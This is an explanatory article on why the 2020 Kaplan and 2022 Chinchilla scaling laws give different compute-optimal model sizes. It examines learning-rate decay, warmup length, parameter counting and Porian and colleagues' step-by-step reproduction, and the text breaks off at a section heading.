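# Why published scaling laws disagree: learning-rate schedules, training details and model depth

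## What do the two best-known scaling laws say, and where do they conflict?

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a neural network will perform from the resources used to train it. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, those resources are the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power used. A full-size training run costs so much that developers can usually afford only one, so they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the method's influence to the same curve holding over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use cheap models to predict how expensive ones will perform.

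The two best-known scaling laws disagree about how a developer should use a growing training budget. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most of the increase should go to a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the model and the training text should grow in equal proportion. Researchers still build on both. For the new scaling formula in *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) at Meta started from the 2022 formula and put back a feature of the 2020 one.

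### The quantities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. The loss, written L, is its average prediction error, measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats means about 13%.

Three quantities drive the loss down. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the model. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the training takes. They hang together through a simple approximation:

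C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four.

With C fixed, N and D trade off directly, so a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. A very small model cannot make use of all its text, while a very large one has too little text to learn from. The compute-optimal split lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. To find it, researchers can train models of many sizes with the same amount of compute and plot loss against size. This produces a valley-shaped IsoFLOP curve, whose lowest point marks the best size.

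If you repeat this for several budgets and plot the best size against the budget on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line whose slope is the size exponent, a. The best N grows as C^a, and since N times D has to match the budget, the best D grows as C^(1−a). The number of tokens per parameter therefore changes as C^(1−2a), which stays constant if a is 0.5 and falls as the budget grows if a is higher.

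Papers also report a second exponent, which measures how fast the loss falls as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explicitly separates it from the size exponent. The disagreement over how to allocate a compute budget is about the size exponent.

The measurements also depend on how each model is trained and on its shape. An optimizer, usually Adam or its variant AdamW, updates the weights in steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero at the start of training (warmup) to avoid instability, then lower it later (decay) so that the weights can settle. A common choice is cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave down to a final step that the developer must fix in advance. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Two models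 with the same number of parameters can also differ in depth, the number of layers, and width, the size of the vector that each layer passes to the next.

### One schedule for every model

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding tables, which map vocabulary and positions to vectors. They trained the models on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

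Almost every run used batches of 2^19 (524,288) tokens and a learning rate that rose for 3,000 steps, then fell along a single cosine curve to zero at step 250,000. By then a model had processed 131 billion tokens, more than five passes over the dataset.

To find the best model size for smaller compute budgets, the team read the loss partway through existing runs instead of starting new ones. A model of size N with batch size B has used a budget C at step C/(6NB), so for any budget they could compare every model's loss at its own step and pick the lowest. This saved compute because one run per model gave a reading at every budget up to the run's full length, but it also means the small-budget readings come from models early in a very long schedule.

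On this reading, the best model size grew as C^0.88. The 2020 paper gives that exponent only in a figure, but *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports it beside the better-known 0.73. The two exponents differ by a correction for batch size.

The reason for the correction is that a large batch wastes compute in a short run. Earlier work by McCandlish, Kaplan and others had found that a training task has a critical batch size. Below it, a bigger batch saves steps at almost no cost in compute. Above it, the extra tokens in each batch bring less and less. The critical size rises as the model improves, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted it as roughly 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens. They then estimated the compute that each run would have needed with a batch far below the critical size:

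C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

The correction is much larger for small compute budgets than for large ones. At a loss of 6 nats, typical of a poor model early in training, the formula gives a critical batch of about 39,000 tokens. The actual batch was thirteen times that, so the correction divides the compute by about 14. At a loss of 3 nats, the critical batch is over a million tokens, and the correction divides the compute by only 1.5. Small budgets therefore move much further left on the plot, which lowers the slope of the line through the points from 0.88 to 0.73.

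So the headline figure of 0.73 rests on a calculation the team made after the experiments. Nobody reran the small models with small batches, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they were "not especially confident" in the critical-batch formula outside the range they had explored.

On the corrected figures, tokens grow only as C^0.27. Nearly all of that growth should go into larger batches, with the number of steps increasing just as C^0.03. People remembered the conclusion that "big models may be more important than big data".

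### A different rule with a similar number

The 2020 paper contains another exponent, 0.74, that is easy to confuse with the 0.73. It belongs to a rule for avoiding overfitting, which is when a model starts to fit the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that if a developer trains repeatedly on a limited dataset until the loss on unseen text stops improving, D has to be at least about 5,000 × N^0.74. By this rule, a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much text.

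The compute-optimal rule applies to a developer who has plenty of text but limited compute and stops training long before the loss levels off. If model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and D grows as C^0.27, then D grows as N^0.37, and a model eight times larger needs only about 2.2 times as much text. D is the size of the dataset in the overfitting rule but the number of tokens processed in the compute-optimal rule.

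Kaplan and colleagues saw that the two rules must eventually conflict, because a model scaled by the compute-optimal rule would at some point be so large for its text that it overfits even on a single pass. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and took this as a sign that their laws would break down at or before that point.

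### A matching schedule for every run

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens from DeepMind's MassiveText dataset. They counted all parameters, including the embedding tables. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million.

The main design change was the learning-rate schedule. They trained each model size several times, for different lengths, and gave each run a cosine decay that ended when the run did, so even short runs finished with a low learning rate. This takes more compute because each length needs its own training run.

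Hoffmann and colleagues then estimated the size exponent in three ways. In one, they trained a family of models of up to 10 billion parameters for four lengths each, the longest sixteen times the shortest. They overlaid all the loss curves and found which model size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. The best size grew as C^0.50.

Hoffmann et al. (2022) used the IsoFLOP method, fixing nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and training models of various sizes at each. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. They found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.49.

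For the last estimate they fitted a formula to the final losses of the runs from both experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. The size exponent follows with a little algebra. Replace D with C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone for a fixed budget. At the bottom of the valley the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

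N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C/6)^β

so the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β). The fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and an exponent of 0.46 before rounding.

This is the least certain of the three figures. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, report that Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI fitted the same formula to Hoffmann's data, corrected what they described as minor errors in the procedure, and got an exponent of 0.51. With this correction, all three methods give roughly 0.5.

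### What the rules recommend

The table shows what each exponent implies for a developer whose compute budget grows tenfold.

| Estimate | Size exponent | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, raw | 0.88 | 7.6× | 1.3× |
| Kaplan and colleagues, batch size corrected | 0.73 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest point of the loss curves | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
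| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 2.9× | 3.5× |

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 looks manageable over a tenfold increase in compute, but it compounds. A thousandfold increase means 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens under the 2020 rule, against about 32 times each under the 2022 rule. The two rules are fairly close within the range where Kaplan and colleagues had data. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that, at 10^21 FLOPs, the older rule calls for a model of 4.7 billion parameters and the newer one for 2.9 billion. The problem arose when developers extended the rules to budgets hundreds of times larger.

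By 2022 the largest models had grown a great deal but were still trained on about the same amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's own Gopher was a model of this kind, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that for Gopher's compute budget, about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, the best model would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using about the same compute.

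Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every evaluation. It scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% on BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and language tasks. Because Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also needed much less compute to run after training.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher is not a clean test of the scaling law, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (AdamW in place of Adam), kept a more precise copy of its weights during training and had a slightly different tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the new optimizer setup clearly beat the old one on a model of 680 million parameters, so some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher doesn't come from the split between parameters and tokens. A smaller experiment in the same paper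 isolates the split better. At 10^21 FLOPs, the team trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size under the 2020 rule, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the best size under their own. Both had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss, which supports their rule, though this is only one pair of runs.

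Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, switching from the 2020 split to the 2022 split was worth as much as 3.7 times more compute. They treated Hoffmann's fitted formula as true and assumed that developers had followed the 2020 rule exactly, though they note that nobody knows which recipe many of the models used. The figure therefore estimates the gain for a developer who had followed the 2020 rule, and it grows with the budget.

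Developers today often depart from both rules on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives 20 tokens per parameter as the usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study, and adds that developers who expect heavy use of a model often train it on far more. They spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run. They still use the compute-optimal split as the baseline for measuring that extra cost.

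### Why the answers might differ

Two careful teams measured the same exponent and got 0.73 (or 0.88) and 0.50. One reason this can happen is that an IsoFLOP curve is very flat near its minimum. At 10^21 FLOPs, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives a best size of about 2 billion parameters, and doubling or halving that size raises the loss by only about 0.015 nats, from roughly 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between identical runs with different random seeds at about 0.02 nats. A developer can therefore miss the best size by a factor of two and lose little, but a researcher will find the minimum hard to locate, because any small handicap that affects some model sizes more than others will shift it. If the handicap also shrinks as budgets grow, so does the shift, and the slope of the fitted line comes out wrong.

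Many differences between the two experiments could create such a handicap. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 team judged short training runs by the early part of long ones. But other training settings were also involved. The 2020 warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or almost 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. The batch was so large that, as Porian and colleagues observe, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The 2020 team tried to correct for the batch size with a formula but did not correct for the warmup.

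The disagreement may also come from how the two teams counted parameters. The 2020 team left the embedding tables out of N and the 2022 team included them, and in a small model those tables can hold a large share of the weights. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to this difference.

The training text also differed, as did the vocabulary, which had 50,257 tokens in 2020 and 32,000 in 2022. To check whether their result depended on the text, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on C4, a public collection of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub, and got 0.50 and 0.53. The text alone is therefore unlikely to explain a figure of 0.73, at least with their training recipe.

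The choice of curve also matters. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their own line bends slightly, so a fit to small models gives a different slope from a fit to large ones, and the 2020 models were mostly small. Their 2022 formula adds separate penalties for model size and amount of text, which implies that more text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau and colleagues measured the interaction between size and text directly and found that it is not zero. The 2022 formula was accurate in the middle of their grid of runs but drifted by several percent at the corners, where a model had far too much or far too little text for its size.

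Model shape is the remaining candidate explanation. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered at a fixed number of parameters, with a model of 6 very wide layers coming within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That supports ignoring depth when predicting the loss, but less so when finding the model size that minimizes it, because a factor of two in size near the minimum changes the loss by less than 1%. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that much of the discrepancy between the two studies reappears in transformers with only 2 layers and a context of 100 tokens, so the disagreement can arise without deep models.

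## How could a learning-rate schedule change the predicted best model size?

Hoffmann and colleagues offered the first explanation for the gap between the two laws in their 2022 paper, attributing it to the learning-rate schedule. In 2024, Porian and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other explanation in the literature. Most of the argument is sound, but the last step is weak, which concludes that because short runs looked worse than they should have, the exponent came out too high.

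### The argument step by step

Hoffmann and colleagues compress the argument into a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Kaplan and colleagues gave every run the same schedule, a cosine decay that ended at about 131 billion tokens.
2. To find out how well a model does on less text, they read the loss partway through one of these long runs, while the learning rate was still high.
3. A model whose learning rate is still high has a higher loss than the same model would have had if its schedule had ended at that point. The partway readings therefore overstate the loss of a short run.
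4. The overstatement is worst for short runs and disappears at 131 billion tokens, where the run and its schedule end together.
5. Training on little text therefore looks worse than it is, and the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does.

At a small budget, a penalty on short runs makes smaller models trained for longer look better, so the apparent best size is too small. At a large budget, the penalty is gone and the apparent best size is about right. A line fitted through these sizes is therefore too steep, and because its slope is the size exponent, the estimated exponent is too large.

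Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the readings taken partway through training "eventually" contribute to the 2020 conclusion, which allows for other causes.

### Do partway readings overstate the loss?

The main evidence for step 3 is an experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the length of a run and varied the length of its cosine schedule. They tried schedules 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the run, at each of two run lengths. The loss became clearly worse once the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

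The reason for that threshold becomes clearer if you work out where the learning rate stands when each run stops. Their standard cosine fell to a tenth of the peak rate, which gives these values:

| Cosine length relative to the run | Learning rate at the end of the run (share of peak) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 91% |

A 25% overshoot leaves the rate at about a fifth of its peak. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that a schedule designed to fall only to a fifth of the peak does clearly worse than one that falls to a tenth, while falling to zero makes little further difference. Both findings indicate that a run needs to end with a learning rate well below a fifth of the peak.

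"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" provides a second piece of evidence. It overlaid the loss curves of shorter and longer runs and picked the lowest loss at each compute budget. Every selected point lay in the last 15% of its run, although a long run could in principle have had the lowest loss at a small budget, partway through its schedule.

Kaplan and colleagues' schedule mismatch was also far larger than any in the overshoot test. A loss reading at 10 billion tokens came from a schedule 13 times too long, and one at 1 billion tokens came from a schedule 131 times too long. Those readings almost certainly overstated the loss.

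But Porian and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues showed only that a mismatched decay gives a higher loss, not that it gives a different scaling law. To show that, Hoffmann and colleagues would have had to run the whole search for the best model size twice, once with matched schedules and once with a single long schedule, and compare the slopes.

### The 2020 team's own test of schedules

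Kaplan and colleagues had also tested schedules and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In an experiment described in an appendix, they trained a 3-million-parameter model with cosine decay, linear decay and several faster and slower decays. They concluded that the schedule is "mostly irrelevant" as long as the learning rates add up to a large enough total and the schedule includes a warmup and a final decay to almost zero.

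The final decay matters here because the test compared complete schedules, while Hoffmann and colleagues' complaint is about incomplete ones. A reading taken at 10 billion tokens from a run designed for 131 billion has had no final decay, so it fails the condition that Kaplan and colleagues set themselves. They left decay all the way to zero out of these comparisons because it tends to give "a fixed improvement close to the end of training", and a partway reading misses that improvement.

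The test also had limited resolution, since identical runs differed by about 0.05 nats. An IsoFLOP curve is flat near its minimum, so a schedule effect too small to show up in this test could still move the minimum. And with only one model, of 3 million parameters, we can't tell whether the effect depends on model size.

The best learning rate depends on how long a run will last, and a short run may be able to use a higher one. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted the rate to model size, using a rule of thumb that gives about 0.0013 for a million parameters and 0.00035 for a billion. But they also acknowledged that they had not tried higher rates for runs that stop well before the loss levels off, as compute-optimal runs do.

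The 2020 and 2022 claims don't really contradict each other on the facts, because the first is about runs trained close to convergence and the second is about runs stopped early.

### What it takes to change the exponent

Suppose that the partway readings did overstate the loss. Whether this makes the exponent too high depends on the form of the overstatement, and Hoffmann and colleagues' own loss formula is a good place to check:

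L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The size term is A/N^α and the data term is B/D^β. The size exponent, a = β/(α+β), is 0.46 with the unrounded values. It doesn't depend on A and B, which affect how large the best model is at a given budget but not how fast that size grows with the budget.

The fitted formula can illustrate the effect of a high learning rate, though the results are not measurements. If a high learning rate adds the same number of nats to every run, the extra loss goes into E and the best model size does not change. If it makes the data term 10% larger for every run, B rises by 10% and the best model gets about 14% smaller at every budget, so the exponent remains 0.46. An experiment can therefore overstate the loss of every run and still get the right exponent.

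The handicap can change the exponent only by changing β, so it has to hurt short runs disproportionately. This requirement is stricter than step 4 of the argument suggests, because the data term already falls by nearly half with every tenfold increase in tokens. Roughly speaking, a handicap raises the exponent only if it fades faster than that, and lowers it if it fades more slowly.

To produce an exponent of 0.73 with α fixed at 0.34, a mismatched schedule would have to raise β from 0.28 to about 0.92. The data term is 0.32 nats at 131 billion tokens, where the mismatch disappears. At 10 billion tokens it should be 0.65 nats, but a β of 0.92 would make it 3.4 nats. The schedule would therefore have to add about 2.7 nats to the loss of a 10-billion-token run, which would double the loss of a billion-parameter model from 2.7 to 5.4. The raw 2020 exponent of 0.88 would require an even more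 extreme β of about 2.5.

A more believable handicap has a much smaller effect. Suppose the mismatch makes the data term 10% (about 0.12 nats) too large at 1 billion tokens, and this error shrinks steadily to zero at 100 billion. Then β rises to about 0.30 and the exponent rises by about 0.02, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the two laws.

This calculation relies on a formula that Videau and colleagues found to be least accurate for models with far too much or too little text for their size. It also assumes that the schedule affects only the data term. If the handicap also depends on model size, α changes too. For example, a handicap that is worst for small models raises α and lowers the exponent. So the calculation can't rule out the schedule hypothesis, but it does show that an overly high loss isn't enough to support it.

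### How far had the learning rate fallen?

Step 4 has another problem, which you can see by working out the 2020 schedule at different points in a run:

| Tokens processed | Learning rate (share of peak) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 32%, still rising |
| 1 billion | 64%, still rising |
| 10 billion | 98.6% |
| 33 billion | 85% |
| 66 billion | 49% |
| 104 billion | 10% |
| 131 billion | 0% |

After 10 billion tokens, the cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate by only about 1.4%. A model has to process more than 100 billion tokens before its learning rate falls to the final rate in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs.

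When Porian and colleagues repeated the experiment at roughly the 2020 compute scale, the best model at every budget needed at most 10 billion tokens. The learning rate was rising or nearly flat over that whole range, so it had barely decayed in any of the compute-optimal measurements. The argument seems to depend on those measurements being a mix of badly decayed short runs and well decayed long ones.

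Every reading was therefore taken without the full benefit of decay, however large that was. This would bend the line only if the benefit varied with run length in the way described above, between about 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. Nobody had measured that in 2022. When Porian and colleagues did, they found that decay had only a small effect on the exponent.

### Does "schedule" include the warmup?

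The first two rows of the table point to a different problem. The warmup lasted almost 1.6 billion tokens, so a run of 1 billion tokens never finished it. The warmup takes up 16% of a run of 10 billion tokens and under 2% of a run of 100 billion. This handicap shrinks very quickly as runs get longer, so it has the form the algebra requires.

Hoffmann and colleagues may have meant to include warmup in their hypothesis. They wrote that the 2020 team had used a fixed "learning rate schedule" for all models, and a schedule normally has both a warmup and a decay. Porian and colleagues accept in an appendix that this broad reading is plausible, but they settle on the narrow one, decay only, for two reasons. The experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues cite as evidence varies the length of the decay but not the warmup, and later writers, including two research teams who published in 2024, took the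 hypothesis to be about decay.

Porian and colleagues say they disproved the hypothesis, and their results support that if it is read narrowly, as a claim about learning-rate decay. If it is read broadly, as a claim about the whole schedule, Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right, because the length of the warmup turned out to explain a good part of the gap. The narrow reading seems fairer to the text, since every sentence of the argument is about a rate that has not yet come down. When a writer says that "the learning-rate schedule" does or doesn't explain the discrepancy, readers should check which part of the schedule the writer means.

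### Larger models and a curved line

Hoffmann and colleagues' second reason is a slight bend in their own line, which is unrelated to schedules. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last third of their points, the three lines gave different predictions for large models. The best model size grew a little more slowly at high budgets than at low ones, so the mostly small models of 2020 would have given a steeper slope even with perfect schedules.

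Their fitting procedure for the three-term formula gave a slightly lower exponent than their two other methods. They attributed the difference to the same curvature, because the procedure treats the low-budget runs as outliers and so follows the larger runs more closely.

That comparison also suggests that the curvature changes the slope by only a few hundredths across models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. To reach a slope of 0.73 or 0.88, the line would have to bend much more sharply below 70 million parameters, where Hoffmann and colleagues had no data. After correcting other settings, Porian and colleagues later got a slope close to 0.5 with models as small as 5 million parameters, so small models alone don't produce a steep line.

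Hoffmann and colleagues left the curvature for future work, but noted that if it continues, the best models at very large compute budgets are even smaller than their law predicts.

### What later surveys repeat

Papers still repeat the schedule explanation, in several versions. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting*. They list the different learning-rate schedule among the reasons Hoffmann and colleagues gave for their different result, along with larger models, later checkpoints and varying numbers of training tokens. They consider the cause hard to pin down because the two studies differed in so many ways.

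Li and colleagues' account of the later work is less reliable. They list learning-rate decay among four factors that Porian and colleagues found "primarily responsible" for the discrepancy, but Porian and colleagues named only three and concluded that decay matters little. The survey also says the study used 16 training runs, but 16 is the number of model sizes, and the study analysed more than 900 runs.

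The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a variant of this explanation, in which Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by extrapolating from early training instead of using runs "trained to convergence". This can't be the difference, because Hoffmann and colleagues didn't train to convergence either. Both teams agreed that compute-optimal training stops well before a model reaches its lowest possible loss. The runs by Hoffmann and colleagues were complete only in the sense that the learning rate had come down by the end.

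Other recent authors explain the disagreement without learning-rate decay. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the 2020 exponent to small models, uncounted embedding parameters and a constant warmup. The literature review in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* lists differences in how researchers count operations, scale the warmup and tune the optimizer.

A weaker claim about schedules has held up better. According to *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), most scaling laws ignore the learning rate, so they can't reliably predict the loss in the middle of training. This is step 3 of the argument without step 5, and Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments support it.

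The raw data from the 2020 runs is not public, so nobody outside the original team can settle the matter by reanalysing them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses 238 measurements from Porian and colleagues' rerun, and keeps only those with the long warmup and the fixed 2020-style decay to avoid mixing schedules in one fit.

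## What did a step-by-step reproduction of the 2020 law find?

Porian and colleagues tested the schedule explanation by reproducing the 2020 experiment and then correcting it one part at a time. On one dataset, their starting recipe gave a size exponent of 0.835, fairly close to the raw 2020 figure of 0.88. Their final recipe gave 0.497, matching the 2022 result. Fitting the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, the fix Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved the exponent by only about 0.03. Most of the drop came from counting the compute used by the model's last layer, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size.

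### The experiment

The team trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each roughly 1.4 times larger than the one before. They used the design of Meta's Llama models, with a width 32 to 64 times the depth, the range Kaplan and colleagues suggested.

They ran every step on two public text collections. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and resembles the 2020 training text. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens of web pages and resembles roughly half of the 2022 mix. The project took more than 900 training runs and 22,300 hours of GPU time.

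They compared models at twelve compute budgets, doubling from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. They recorded a run's loss each time it crossed one of these budgets, so a single run could provide data for several budgets, as in the 2020 paper.

Because the loss valley is so flat, the team took several steps to find the best size at each budget:

1. They trained small models with seven different random seeds to see how much the loss varies by chance. On RefinedWeb they put the standard deviation at 0.05 nats for very poor models (a loss above 7) and 0.002 nats for good ones (a loss below 3).
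2. They added random noise of that size to every measured loss, drew a smooth curve through the points and noted the model size at its lowest point.
3. They repeated this many times. The median of the results is their estimate of the best size, and the spread is its uncertainty.
4. They fitted the size exponent to these best sizes, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

The team dropped a budget from the fit if more than half of its noisy curves had their lowest point at the smallest or largest model, since the true minimum could lie outside the range of sizes they had trained.

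### From 0.835 to 0.497

The reproduction started with the same batch size, warmup and cosine decay as the 2020 runs. It also used the 2020 method of counting parameters, which leaves out the model head. The head is the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The reproduction copied the 2020 settings but used a newer architecture and a 2,048-token context, twice as long as in 2020. Even so, the exponent on OpenWebText2 was 0.864, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.90 that includes the original 0.88. On RefinedWeb it was 0.835, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.85, just below the original. OpenWebText2 is the fairer comparison because its text is closer to what Kaplan and colleagues used.

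The table shows how the exponent changed with the repairs. The last column gives the range of the best number of tokens per parameter across the budgets. With an exponent of 0.5, that number would be the same at every budget.

| Recipe | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings and 2020 parameter count | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
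| + compute of the head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| + warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| + decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and beta-2 tuned, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

Counting the head requires no new training, whereas all the other corrections change how the models train. The losses stay the same, but each model's size and compute are larger than in the 2020 count. That count leaves out a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so correcting it changes the slope of the fitted line. This lowers the exponent by about 0.13 on RefinedWeb and about 0.165 on OpenWebText2.

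### A warmup longer than the run

The 2020 warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, is very long for a small model. According to the final tuned law, the best use of the smallest budget is a model of about 12 million parameters trained on about 180 million tokens. Under the 2020 schedule, that run would end during warmup, with the learning rate at 11% of its peak.

A smaller model gets more tokens for the same compute, so it gets further through the learning-rate warmup before the budget runs out. This gives it an advantage over the 12-million-parameter model that is unrelated to which size is better. Even the smallest model, with 5 million parameters, gets only about 400 million tokens from this budget and finishes at a quarter of the peak learning rate. Porian and colleagues write that small budgets force models to use more tokens than they otherwise would, in order to "escape" the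 warmup.

Once the budget is large enough to get past the warmup, the warmup is no longer a reason to add tokens. The best number of tokens then grows slowly and most of the extra compute goes into model size, which makes the line steep. In the extreme case, if the best run were 1.57 billion tokens long at every budget, model size would grow in direct proportion to compute, and the exponent would be 1.

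The 2020 paper already contained signs of the problem. In one of its figures, the best number of steps at many budgets was about 3,000 or fewer, so the "best" models had barely finished learning-rate warmup.

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters. With this change, the best run at every budget was at least five times as long as its warmup, and the exponent fell from 0.706 to 0.602.

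They checked the rule on one model with 108 million parameters (N), trained on about 2.1 billion tokens:

| Warmup | Share of the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| N/4 tokens | 1% | 3.546 |
| N/2 | 3% | 3.542 |
| N | 5% | 3.532 |
| 2N | 10% | 3.528 |
| 4N | 21% | 3.536 |
| 8N | 41% | 3.543 |
| 16N | 83% | 3.586 |

Warmups of N to 4N tokens work about equally well. The 16N warmup is about 1.7 billion tokens, slightly longer than the one from 2020, and it raises the loss by 0.054 nats compared with the rule. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, a model twice the best size at this budget has a loss only about 0.04 nats higher, so a penalty of 0.054 nats that depends on run length can move the apparent best size a long way. At the smallest budgets the penalty was much larger, and shortening the warmup lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats.

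The rule is only a heuristic, and newer work suggests that the best warmup depends on more than model size. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained models of about 60, 100 and 350 million parameters with many combinations of peak learning rate and warmup length. At low peak rates, a short warmup was enough and the best length hardly changed as runs got longer, but at high peak rates the best length increased with the length of the run.

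They explain this with a simple model of the loss as a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A high learning rate makes fast progress along the shallow directions but overshoots in the steep ones, so the error there oscillates and fades slowly. A warmup passes through lower rates that remove this error but slow progress along the shallow directions. This slowdown matters less the longer the run, while the benefit lasts.

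Their best runs spent 23%, 39% and 31% of training on warmup for the three model sizes. These warmups used 14 to 68 times as many tokens as the model had parameters, far more than the rule of N tokens. But the runs were also much longer for their size, at 46 to 289 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the test above. The two results are closer when warmup is measured as a share of the run.

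None of this justifies the 2020 warmup, because a short run with a high learning rate still needs a shorter warmup than a long run does. But the later tuning step may have missed some better pairs of warmup and learning rate. Porian and colleagues fixed the warmup before searching for the best learning rate, and Topollai and Choromanska found that a cap on the warmup can make a good high learning rate look bad.

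### Matched decay

Next, Porian and colleagues matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had called for. For each budget, they picked seven models that would get between 1 and 100 tokens per parameter and trained each one with a cosine decay that reached 1% of the peak rate at the end of the run. The exponent fell from 0.602 to 0.571 on RefinedWeb and from 0.603 to 0.574 on OpenWebText2. Matched decay lowered the loss and doubled the compute the experiment used, but it closed only about 30% of the remaining gap between the exponent and 0.5.

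In the final step, they removed the learning-rate decay again and held the rate constant after the warmup. This tests the schedule hypothesis more strictly than adding decay does, because if the 2022 law depended on a well-designed decay, it shouldn't appear in runs without one. The law still appeared, with an exponent of 0.497.

Pearce and Song, working independently at about the same time, also reproduced the 2022 exponent without any decay. The agreement is encouraging, but their models had no more than 5 million parameters, so it covers only the bottom of the range of model sizes.

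Porian and colleagues report no runs that combine tuned settings with matched decay, so the 0.03 is the effect of decay on a recipe that still had other faults.

### A few hundred updates

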